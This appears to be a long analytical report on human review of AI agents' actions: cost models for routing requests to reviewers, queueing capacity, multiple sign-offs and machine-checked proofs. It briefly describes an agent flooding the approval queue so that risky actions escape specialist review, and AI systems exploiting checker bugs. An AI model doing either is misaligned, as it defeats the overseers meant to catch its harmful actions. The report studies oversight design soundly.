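Automatic acceptance has an expected loss of p·H, the chance of a bad action times its harm. With the same symbols as in the earlier formula for the value of an approval step, and D for the cost of the delay, a reviewer's total is

p·(1 − c)·H + (1 − p)·f·B + R + D

The invented requests below go to three different places. The generalist catches 15% of bad actions for $2 a review, and the specialist catches 80% for $40 a review plus $10 in delay costs. Each wrongly refuses 3% of good actions.

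| Request | Chance it is bad | Harm if bad | Loss if wrongly refused | Accept automatically | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename columns in an internal report | 0.1% | $500 | $50 | **$0.50** | $3.90 | $51.60 |
| Email a discount to 400 customers | 1% | $4,000 | $50 | $40 | **$37** | $59 |
| Change who can log in to the payment system | 2% | $20,000 | $500 | $400 | $357 | **$145** |

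Researchers usually study systems that answer questions, not ones that approve actions. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give the standard loss for a system with several experts:

L = [the system answers and is wrong] + Σ cⱼ·[the system passes the case to expert j]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The cost cⱼ can vary by case and can include expert j's errors and their fee. A system that minimizes this loss sends each case wherever the expected cost is lowest.

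L is hard to minimize directly because a small adjustment to the system usually leaves L unchanged or makes it jump. Researchers therefore minimize a smoother substitute during training. Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimizing their substitutes yields perfect routing if the type of model they train is capable of it. This guarantee describes what happens with plenty of data, so it offers little to a firm with few past cases.

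The data are also expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that training normally requires every expert's answer to every example. At $40 a review, having four specialists each review 1,000 past requests would cost $160,000. The paper proposes methods that consult only some of the experts on each example.

An agent can also decide when to hand over a task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a rule for an AI model that can pass its work to a stronger one. Just before answering, the model should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of the handover and L is here the cost of a wrong answer. If a specialist is right 95% of the time, a handover costs $40 and an error costs $10,000, the cutoff is 94.6%. The rule fails when the agent is confidently wrong, and Shaikh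 concludes that better estimates of the agent's chance of success matter more than a cleverer rule.

### When a specialist is worth the price

The same totals show when a firm should pay for a specialist instead of a generalist. Let the generalist have catch rate c₁ and review cost R₁, and the specialist c₂ and R₂. If both wrongly refuse good actions equally often and delay costs nothing, those terms cancel, and the specialist is the better choice when

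H > (R₂ − R₁) / (p·(c₂ − c₁))

If 1% of actions are bad, a non-specialist catches 15% of them at $2 per review, and a specialist catches 80% at $40 per review, then the specialist costs $38 more per request and stops an extra 0.65 bad actions per 100 requests. The extra cost is justified if each of those bad actions would do at least $38 / (0.01 × 0.65), or about $5,850, in harm.

This threshold falls to about $1,170 if 5% of actions are bad and rises to about $58,000 if 0.1% are. Picking out the suspicious requests therefore saves more than negotiating a lower fee. Training generalists also raises the threshold. If they caught 50% of bad actions, a specialist would be worth the extra cost only when the harm exceeded about $12,700. A delay that costs $10 raises the original threshold to about $7,400.

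The calculation compares only two reviewers. Refusing the request without any review can be cheaper than either.

### What a router can't learn from cases it accepts

The software that applies these rules, called a router, needs data on how often each type of action is bad. No person judges the actions it accepts automatically. Some mistakes become obvious anyway, such as deleting a live database, but others, such as sending a customer's file to the wrong firm, may go unnoticed for years.

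Suppose 5% of a certain type of action are bad. There is a 36% chance that the first 20 a specialist reviews will all be good. A router that relies on the observed rate would then classify this type as safe and stop sending it for review, so it would receive no more evidence to correct the mistake. If the router's estimate of the danger is too high instead, it keeps sending requests to the specialist, whose answers eventually correct the estimate.

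*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the router act on a pessimistic estimate of the share of bad actions. After 20 good actions out of 20, the true share could plausibly be as high as 14%, so the router assumes a share close to that and keeps asking. As evidence accumulates, the pessimistic estimate approaches the observed share.

They tested the method in simulations with small language models answering math and medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of those answers that agreed. This score was a poor guide on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time. The researchers then measured each router's excess cost over the best possible rule. On the medical questions, a router that took the confidence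 score at face value had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best pessimistic router. On the math questions, where the score was more informative, that router did about as well as the basic pessimistic method.

The simulated experts were always right, but real approvers make mistakes. If specialists miss 20% of bad actions, the router will record the ones they miss as good.

Pessimism also takes up a lot of specialists' time. If a bad action does $10,000 of harm, the specialist in the earlier comparison is worth the extra cost when more than about 0.6% of actions are bad. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, a firm would need about 500 reviews with no bad actions, which would take one specialist 20 days at 25 reviews a day.

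### A price for a specialist's time

So far, this report has treated the burden of each review as fixed. But when a specialist is busy, taking on one request means delaying or dropping another. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) give each person or AI model a fixed share of the tasks. They prove that the best rule sends each task to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price", which is higher for those in greater demand. Their software raises this price for anyone, human or AI, who has received more than their share of tasks, and lowers it for anyone who has received less.

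Suppose a review costs $40, and the security specialist's time carries an additional shadow price of $30 per review, while the database engineer's carries none. Among requests to change database permissions, 1% are bad, and each bad one does $10,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $100 per request. The security specialist would catch 80% of the bad requests and the engineer 70%. The security specialist's review is therefore worth $80 − $70 = $10 and the engineer's $70 − $40 = $30, so the request goes to the engineer. If the other figures were the same for a password request but the engineer would catch only 20% of the bad ones, it would go to the security specialist.

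In experiments with image, text and tabular data, this kind of routing made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. One experiment paired a human with an image-recognition program. In another, two programs trained on tissue images from different hospitals each took half of the images from a third hospital. The learned routing had an error rate of about 23%, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark that had learned from all the test data in advance and had no capacity limits. The fixed shares also ensured that the router kept learning about every human and program. But Wu and colleagues assumed that the correct answer becomes known right after each task, which seldom happens with approvals.

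Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, let the penalty for sending a request to a person depend on the length of the queue. They prove that, in their model, the optimal rule automates some requests it would otherwise send to people as the backlog grows. When the AI becomes less reliable, the rule sends people more requests if the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

This can be dangerous in an approval step. In the table of three requests, the specialist is the cheapest reviewer for the change to payment logins only while the delay costs less than about $220. On a very busy day, the rule would give this request to a generalist who catches 15% of bad actions. An agent that flooded the queue, by accident or under an attacker's influence, could keep its riskiest actions from reaching a specialist.

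A firm can prevent this by deciding in advance which requests must always go to a specialist. But Wang and Rachev also prove that if such requests arrive faster on average than people can review them, every routing rule either breaks the safety limit or lets the queue grow without end. Only more reviewers or fewer requests can solve that. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building controls into agent systems, requires the system to refuse an action if nobody can review it in time.

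Reviewers may ration their attention even if the router does not. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, calculate when a reviewer with a queue should bother to check a piece of AI work. The reviewer should check it only if the chance of an error exceeds

θ / (κ·K)

where θ is the cost of making everyone else in the queue wait, κ measures how quickly checking reduces the risk, and K is the loss from a missed error. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer lets more through. In one of their examples, risky work becomes more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the cutoff from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer checks less just when there is more to find. This is mathematics and not an observation of real reviewers, but it suggests that a firm should run seeded tests in busy weeks as well as quiet ones.

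### How many specialists 2,000 requests need

Suppose a firm's agents make 2,000 approval requests a day, and 80 of them (4%) need a specialist. Of these, 50 concern databases, 20 security, 8 finance and 2 law. Each specialist can review 25 requests a day.

The total is only 3.2 people's work, but the firm needs six specialists. Requests don't arrive evenly, and a lawyer can't help with a backlog of database changes. For a single specialist, Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

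ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of the specialist's time that reviews take up, m is the average length of a review, and v measures how much that length varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean). If the specialist can complete 25 reviews a day, m is 0.04 days. A common assumption about random review times gives v = 1. With 20 requests a day, ρ is 0.8 and the average wait is 0.16 days, so a request takes 0.2 days including the review. With 24 requests a day, it takes a full day, five times as long.

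The table gives the minimum number of specialists needed to keep each queue from growing without limit, and the average time to a decision in an eight-hour day. It also gives these figures for ten times as many requests.

| Field | Requests a day | Specialists | Average time | Ten times the requests | Specialists | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 50 | 3 | 28 minutes | 500 | 21 | 34 minutes |
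| Security | 20 | 1 | 96 minutes | 200 | 9 | 32 minutes |
| Finance | 8 | 1 | 28 minutes | 80 | 4 | 34 minutes |
| Law | 2 | 1 | 21 minutes | 20 | 1 | 96 minutes |
| Total | 80 | 6 | | 800 | 35 | |

A firm that receives an average of 50 requests a day needs three database specialists, even though two could review exactly 50, because two could never make up the time they lose on mornings when few requests arrive. Large teams waste less time because whoever is free can take the next request, so with ten times as many requests, the firm needs about six times as many specialists.

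A firm may be able to add many agents in an afternoon, but hiring 29 specialists could take years. If it keeps only its original six, they can review at most 145 of the 800 daily requests: 75 about databases, 25 each about security and finance, and all 20 about law. After a five-day week, 2,125 database requests would be waiting, or 28 days' work for the three database specialists.

### Ways to reduce the load

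A firm has to know how many reviews its specialists can do well before it chooses a remedy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes comparing daily workload with the daily error rate for each type of task, and capping the workload below the point where errors start to rise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds the limit. Pausing agents gives temporary relief, but if the load stays too high, the firm has to change which requests go to the specialists.

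An automatic first check is the easiest way to do that. Suppose 1% of the 500 daily database requests are bad, or five a day. If the three specialists review 75 requests chosen at random and catch 80% of the bad ones they see, they stop 0.6 bad actions a day. Now suppose a check selects 50 requests that include 89% of the bad ones, the share that Anthropic's classifier caught in its August test. At the same 80% catch rate, the specialists stop about 3.6 bad actions a day while reviewing 25 fewer requests.

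Such a check may miss the errors that matter. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a migration that will slow down the shop looks ordinary. The check also tends to repeat its mistakes, and no person sees the requests it accepts. Having specialists review those requests too would seldom be worth the cost. Only about one in 800 would be bad, so by the earlier calculation a specialist would be worth the extra cost over a generalist only for actions that could do more than about $48,000 of harm.

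A firm could instead use AI to prepare requests for the specialist. This relieves an overloaded specialist only if checking the AI's work and fixing missed errors takes less time than reviewing the request by hand. Suppose a specialist gets 30 requests a day and each takes an average of 0.04 days to review, for a total of 1.2 days' work. If AI help cuts that average to 0.03 days, repairs included, the specialist has to use it for more than two-thirds of the requests to keep up. AI help can also lengthen waits even when it shortens the average task, because some tasks need long repairs. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, it reduces the average task from 60 minutes to 51, but 15% of tasks come back for long repairs. When tasks arrive at a rate of one every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it.

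Specialists can also review a random sample of actions after the agent has carried them out. This delays no one, and the specialists can do it when they are less busy. The sample also gives the router evidence it otherwise lacks about the actions it accepts. But sampling finds problems slowly. If five of the 500 daily database actions share the same fault and specialists review 20 a day, they will take about six days on average to catch one, after about 30 faulty actions have gone ahead. That delay may be tolerable for changes the firm can reverse from a backup, but sampling is a poor way to supervise payments or messages to customers, because the money or information has already left the firm before the review.

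For rare fields, several firms can share an outside specialist. The two legal requests a day in the first example take up 8% of a lawyer's time. Ten such firms could share one lawyer and get answers in 0.2 days on average, but with twelve firms the average would rise to a full day. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, a study of thousands of US law offices, builds on the same idea, that knowledge is more valuable the more its owner uses it. Sharing also shortens queues in busier fields. If five firms each have one security specialist and 20 requests a day, pooling the specialists cuts the average time to get an answer from 96 minutes to about 30.

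The disadvantages are that outsiders know less about each firm, such as how many of its customers never gave an email address, and that the firm has to let them see confidential records. The pool helps least when all its members are busy at once, for example at the end of the tax year or after an update to an agent they all use.

Narrower permissions reduce the number of requests. An agent that can mark customers as inactive but can't delete them won't ask an engineer to approve deletions. If 400 of the 500 database requests were deletions, 100 would remain, which is still more than three specialists can review. Unlike the other remedies, this one also limits the harm from actions that nobody reviews. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a flood of requests to human reviewers should automatically narrow the agent's permissions or add a second approver.

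An automatic rule like this could also penalize an agent for a busy month in which it did nothing wrong. Narrow permissions make agents less useful, and employees who lose patience may give an agent their own broader access. Permissions also can't prevent an agent from using a permitted action harmfully, such as by sending the auditor a report that contains the full invoice data.

Finally, the firm can refuse actions in fields where it has no approver. This sounds extreme, but it can be cheaper than review. With 1% bad actions, $10,000 of harm from each and a $50 loss for each good action refused, the expected costs per request are:

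| Policy | Cost per request |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | $100.00 |
| Specialist review (80% catch rate, 3% false-rejection rate, $40 a review) | $61.49 |
| Refuse everything | $49.50 |

Refusing everything is best here because the good actions are worth so little. If each were worth more than about $62, using the specialist would be better, and above about $101, even accepting everything would be better than refusing everything. A firm that knows what an agent's work in a field is worth can therefore decide whether to hire an approver, share one or keep the agent out of that field.

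Refusing a request can be unsafe. If an agent asks to lock an account that a thief is emptying, refusing because the security specialist is asleep lets the theft continue. The firm should identify such emergencies in advance and let the agent take a limited, reversible step, such as freezing the account until morning. The firm should also tell employees which work the agent will refuse and whom to ask instead. Otherwise someone may run a refused command by hand, without any review or the knowledge to judge it.

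## Approving actions that no single person can judge

Some actions cross several fields, so the firm has specialists who can judge each part but nobody who can judge the whole action. Others are too hard for any specialist the firm can find to judge, such as replacing a program with a faster one that an AI invented and no engineer fully understands. People can still help judge both kinds, but only by answering a narrower question than "Is this action right?"

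### Specialists who can only rule things out

Suppose the checkout at an online shop keeps failing. An agent decides which of four parts is at fault (the website, the payment software, the database or the network) and asks permission to undo that part's latest update. The firm has an engineer for each part. None of them can confirm the agent's diagnosis, but each can usually say whether their own part was working.

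Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to combine such answers. In their example, a heart specialist rules out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. The firm could apply their method to past checkout failures in four steps:

1. For each failure, pick one of the four engineers at random and ask only, "Did your part cause this?"
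2. If the answer is yes, record the cause. If it is no, record that part as ruled out.
3. Among the failures with a ruled-out part, find the share q in which the agent had named a different part.
4. With K possible causes, estimate the agent's accuracy as (K − 1)·q − (K − 2).

The formula corrects for errors the engineers miss. When the agent is wrong, it has named one of the three working parts. The engineer who answered no is equally likely to work on any of those three, so the engineers catch one wrong diagnosis in three. If they contradict the agent in 20 of 300 cases, it was probably wrong in about 60. Here q is 0.933, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2, or 80%.

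From this, the firm learns how often the agent's diagnoses are wrong, which it needs to know to route them, but not whether today's diagnosis is right. To check today's diagnosis, it would have to consult more of the engineers. If each of the three engineers whose parts the agent did not name rules out their own part, only the agent's diagnosis is left, provided the list of possible causes is complete.

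A "no" gives less information than a full answer, so the firm needs more "no" answers to reach the same precision. Matching n full answers takes n·(1 + (K − 2)/A) "no" answers, where K is the number of possible causes and A is the agent's accuracy. With four causes and 80% accuracy, the firm needs 350 "no" answers for every 100 full ones. With 16 causes and 20% accuracy, it needs 7,100.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on AI models answering multiple-choice questions. The table compares each model's score on the full answer key with two estimates. One uses only "no" answers, 300 per test (120 for GPQA), and the other combines full answers with a larger number of "no" answers.

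| Questions | Full answer key | "No" answers only (standard deviation) | Both kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 78.0% | 77.0% (8.0 points) | 78.0% |
| Medical licensing (MedQA) | 92.7% | 92.7% (2.7 points) | 91.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.5% | 59.2% (9.4 points) | 65.1% |
| Mathematics | 44.2% | 48.4% (7.7 points) | 44.9% |
| Mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.9% | 80.4% (5.0 points) | 83.9% |

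The "no" answers gave roughly the right score on average, but a single estimate could be far from it. The method did worst on a small set of Japanese financial reports that the model had to sort into 16 industries. There, the model's estimated accuracy was 11% based on "no" answers, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and 19% based on full answers.

Yin and colleagues also used these scores to guide software that designs teams of AI agents. The resulting teams beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions, but the researchers calculated the score in two ways and reported whichever worked better.

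No specialists took part in this work. Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers from answer keys, so every one was correct. Real engineers sometimes miss a fault in their own part, and the formula magnifies their mistakes. If each engineer in the checkout example wrongly cleared their own part in 10% of the failures it caused, an agent with 80% accuracy would appear to have 73%. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which a contract or research plan does not have.

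### What several sign-offs cost

When an action crosses several fields, firms often require a yes from a specialist in each. Every extra approver is another chance to refuse a good action. If n approvers independently refuse a share f of good actions, together they block

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Three approvers who each wrongly refuse 5% block about 14% of good actions. Five block 23%, and ten block 40%.

The same formula overstates how many bad actions a group will catch if its members miss the same ones, as approvers tend to. If three approvers each catch 60% of bad actions independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. Approvers may share misses because they rely on the same source, as the two database consultants might. But even people who never influence each other will tend to miss the same actions, because subtle errors are harder for everyone to catch than obvious ones.

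Suppose none of the three can recognize a fifth of the bad actions, and each catches 75% of the rest. Each approver alone still catches 60%, so a seeded test of individuals would show no difference, but together they catch only 79%. Adding more approvers blocks more good actions and can never raise the share of bad actions caught above 80%.

Approvers from different fields can catch more bad actions together than they would if their misses were independent, because they tend to miss different errors. Suppose bad actions divide equally into business, technical and legal errors, and each of three specialists catches 80% of the errors in their own field and none of the others. Each catches only 27% of all bad actions. Together they would catch 61% if their misses were independent, but they actually catch 80%. That falls to 72% if a tenth of the errors arise only from a combination of fields,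 such as a technical change that is harmless until a contract makes it a breach. Someone therefore has to look for these combined errors, even if that person is expert in none of the fields.

A majority vote would reduce wrong refusals. If blocking an action took two refusals from three approvers, and each approver wrongly refused 5% of good actions, the group would block less than 1% of good actions. But the engineer and the head of sales could outvote the lawyer on a point of law. Letting each specialist refuse alone is safer, but only for a stated fault in their own field. The specialist should then send the action back for correction.

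Requiring several sign-offs also means paying for several reviews. In the earlier example, 1% of actions are bad and each does $10,000 of harm, so accepting everything costs $100 per request on average, while three specialist reviews at $40 each cost $120. If each approver catches 60% of bad actions and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones, and each wrong refusal costs $50, going from one approver to three saves money only when a bad action does more than about $25,000 of harm, or about $45,000 with the shared blind spot.

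### Ruling on one alleged error

Adding sign-offs does not help when nobody understands the action. People may still be able to check a specific claim about it, as the office manager could check whether Mrs. Lopez would disappear.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) introduces a test of AI models based on this principle. The test relies on witnesses, the paper's term for evidence of an error that someone can check by reading only a small part of an answer. Examples include a failing test case and a counterexample to one step of a proof.

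Eight AI models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and answered the others' questions. The author of a question could accept another model's answer or allege a specific error in it. The two models could then debate the allegation before the remaining models voted on it. If the vote was not unanimous, a person decided.

The models made about 620 allegations against answers, and only 44 went to human adjudicators. The adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including AI, and could skip questions outside their competence. A second person reviewed any low-confidence ruling. Including preliminary experiments, people ruled on 186 allegations in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each.

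The resulting ranking of the models agreed well with their scores on established mathematics contests. It barely changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that ruling on an allegation is much easier than answering the question, but the evidence is weak because people decided so few cases that replacing them could hardly have changed the ranking.

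The method is better at showing that an answer is wrong than that it is right. An error confirmed by a person shows that the answer is wrong, but when nobody finds an error, the available critics may have missed one. Marro and colleagues used another AI model to compare pairs of answers to the same question, using only answers that nobody had proved wrong. The two answers contradicted each other in about 4% of the pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs had to be wrong.

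In the benchmark, a critic could allege that an answer left out steps a reader needed to check it, and the answer lost if the allegation held up. A firm could likewise refuse an action when the agent can't explain a crucial step. The benchmark rejected an allegation if the answer was wrong for some other reason, but an approver should refuse the action for any fault they find.

Unlike the people who skipped questions, most approvers have no option to skip a request. An approval screen with only Approve and Reject should have a third button, "I can't judge this," that sends the request elsewhere.

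### Proofs that a program checks

In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof, so an approver does not have to wait for someone to allege an error. The most popular of these programs among mathematicians is Lean, which is also the language they write the proofs in. Lean rejects a proof if any step does not follow.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an AI model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated one, and the other two relied on the construction in that manuscript. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count 14 more that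 needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics.

Few people could referee even one of these manuscripts, and no one could referee them all. With a Lean proof, the reader only has to judge whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. Xena gives an example that is easy to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts that sentence as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false because Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

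Someone would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

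How much a person has to read varies enormously:

- *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts everything a reader must check into 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project.
- *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) has 1.9 million lines, and its authors consider reading them all unrealistic. They still check the definitions and the theorem themselves.
- For a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, the essential definitions alone take about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

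*Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a software tool that picks out the definitions that could change a theorem's meaning, but judging them can still take a rare specialist. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured ten proofs that OpenAI released in August. The statements make up only 0.263% of the code, but they contain 218 custom definitions that a reader has to compare with the standard ones. The statement of one result, which concerns a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes, is 223 lines long, and judging it takes an expert in that branch of algebra who also reads Lean fluently. A critic disputed the result within a day, others disputed the critique, and the question was still open four weeks later.

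Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can fully take over this judgment. A program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, and someone then has to decide whether the second statement expresses what was meant. An AI model can read the original question and give an opinion, as a human expert would, but some of its opinions will be wrong, and a firm would have to measure how often.

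The best approver is often the person who posed the question. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code, and an author of the original paper helped check that the formal theorem matched it. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. In both cases, the approver already knows what the statement should say.

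The approver also has to trust the checker. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls believing a Lean-checked result "basically an appeal to authority." The part of Lean that checks proofs has had a bug, and Xena warns that AI systems may exploit such weaknesses. A second, independent checker reduces this risk, and OpenAI's August release included settings for one. Even so, relying on a small program that checks every step is much safer than relying on the agent's assurance.

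### From theorems to agents' actions

In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, discusses extending machine-checked proof to AI-written software and agents. The approver would then judge a specification, a precise statement of what must be true after the action, and software would check that the action meets it.

The office manager's command shows how this could go wrong. The manager might ask for a guarantee that no two remaining customers share an email address. The command meets that specification but still deletes nearly everyone without an email address. A better specification is that every deleted customer had the same email address as a customer who remains. The command fails this one, and the manager can understand why without reading any code. But a specialist who has seen such failures is more likely than the manager to think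 of it.

Most actions have only partial checks:

| Action | What software can check first | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a proof | Every step | Whether the formal statement says what was meant |
| Replace a program with a faster one | Whether both give the same results, by tests or by proof | Whether the old results were right |
| Change a database | The effects on a copy | Whether those effects are acceptable |
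| Pay an invoice | Whether the account and amount match the records | Whether the goods arrived and the records are right |
| Change a patient's treatment | Dose limits and known drug interactions | Whether this patient will be better off |
| Settle a lawsuit | Whether the cited rulings exist | Whether the offer is a good one |
| Fund a research project | Whether the budget adds up | Almost everything else |

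In the last three rows, the important question is about the future or what people value, and no calculation settles it beforehand. Marro and colleagues likewise warn against extending their method to subjects where errors leave no evidence a person can check.

### Trials, delay and refusal

If nobody can judge an action and no check exists, the firm can try a small, reversible version first. An agent that wants to change prices for 50,000 customers could start with 100. This limits the harm but produces limited evidence. If n trials all go well, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. After 100 customers without a problem, it could still be about 3%, or 1,500 of the 50,000 customers.

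A trial also has to reveal failures quickly. Deleting 100 old records and keeping a backup for a month may show whether anyone needs them that month, but it is unlikely to show whether a tax auditor will need them three years later. Some harms appear only at full scale. For example, a trading strategy can work until it is large enough to move the market. Other actions have no small version, because a firm can't send part of a legal notice or take back a secret it has told one person.

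Delay makes sense when waiting is likely to produce information. Anyone who waited a day before building on OpenAI's three faulty manuscripts would have avoided the error. Waiting is worth p·r·H, where r is the share of bad actions it would expose and, as before, p is the share of actions that are bad and H is the harm each does. If 1% of actions are bad and each does $100,000 of harm, a delay that costs $200 is worthwhile if it exposes more than a fifth of the bad ones. The firm should say in advance what it is waiting for, such as a specialist's return or the result of a trial, and what it will do if nothing arrives. Otherwise it will end up either refusing the action without admitting it or approving it later with no better grounds.

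That leaves refusal. If a good action gains the firm G and a bad one costs it H, accepting an unreviewed action is worthwhile only if the chance that it is bad is below

G / (G + H)

For an action that would either gain $5,000 or lose $1 million, the highest acceptable failure rate is about 0.5%. To show that the rate is this low, the firm would need about 600 similar actions without a failure. It has no such record for a new kind of action, and the agent's confidence can't replace one. In that case, the firm should refuse and ask the agent for an action with a smaller possible loss or a result that somebody can check.
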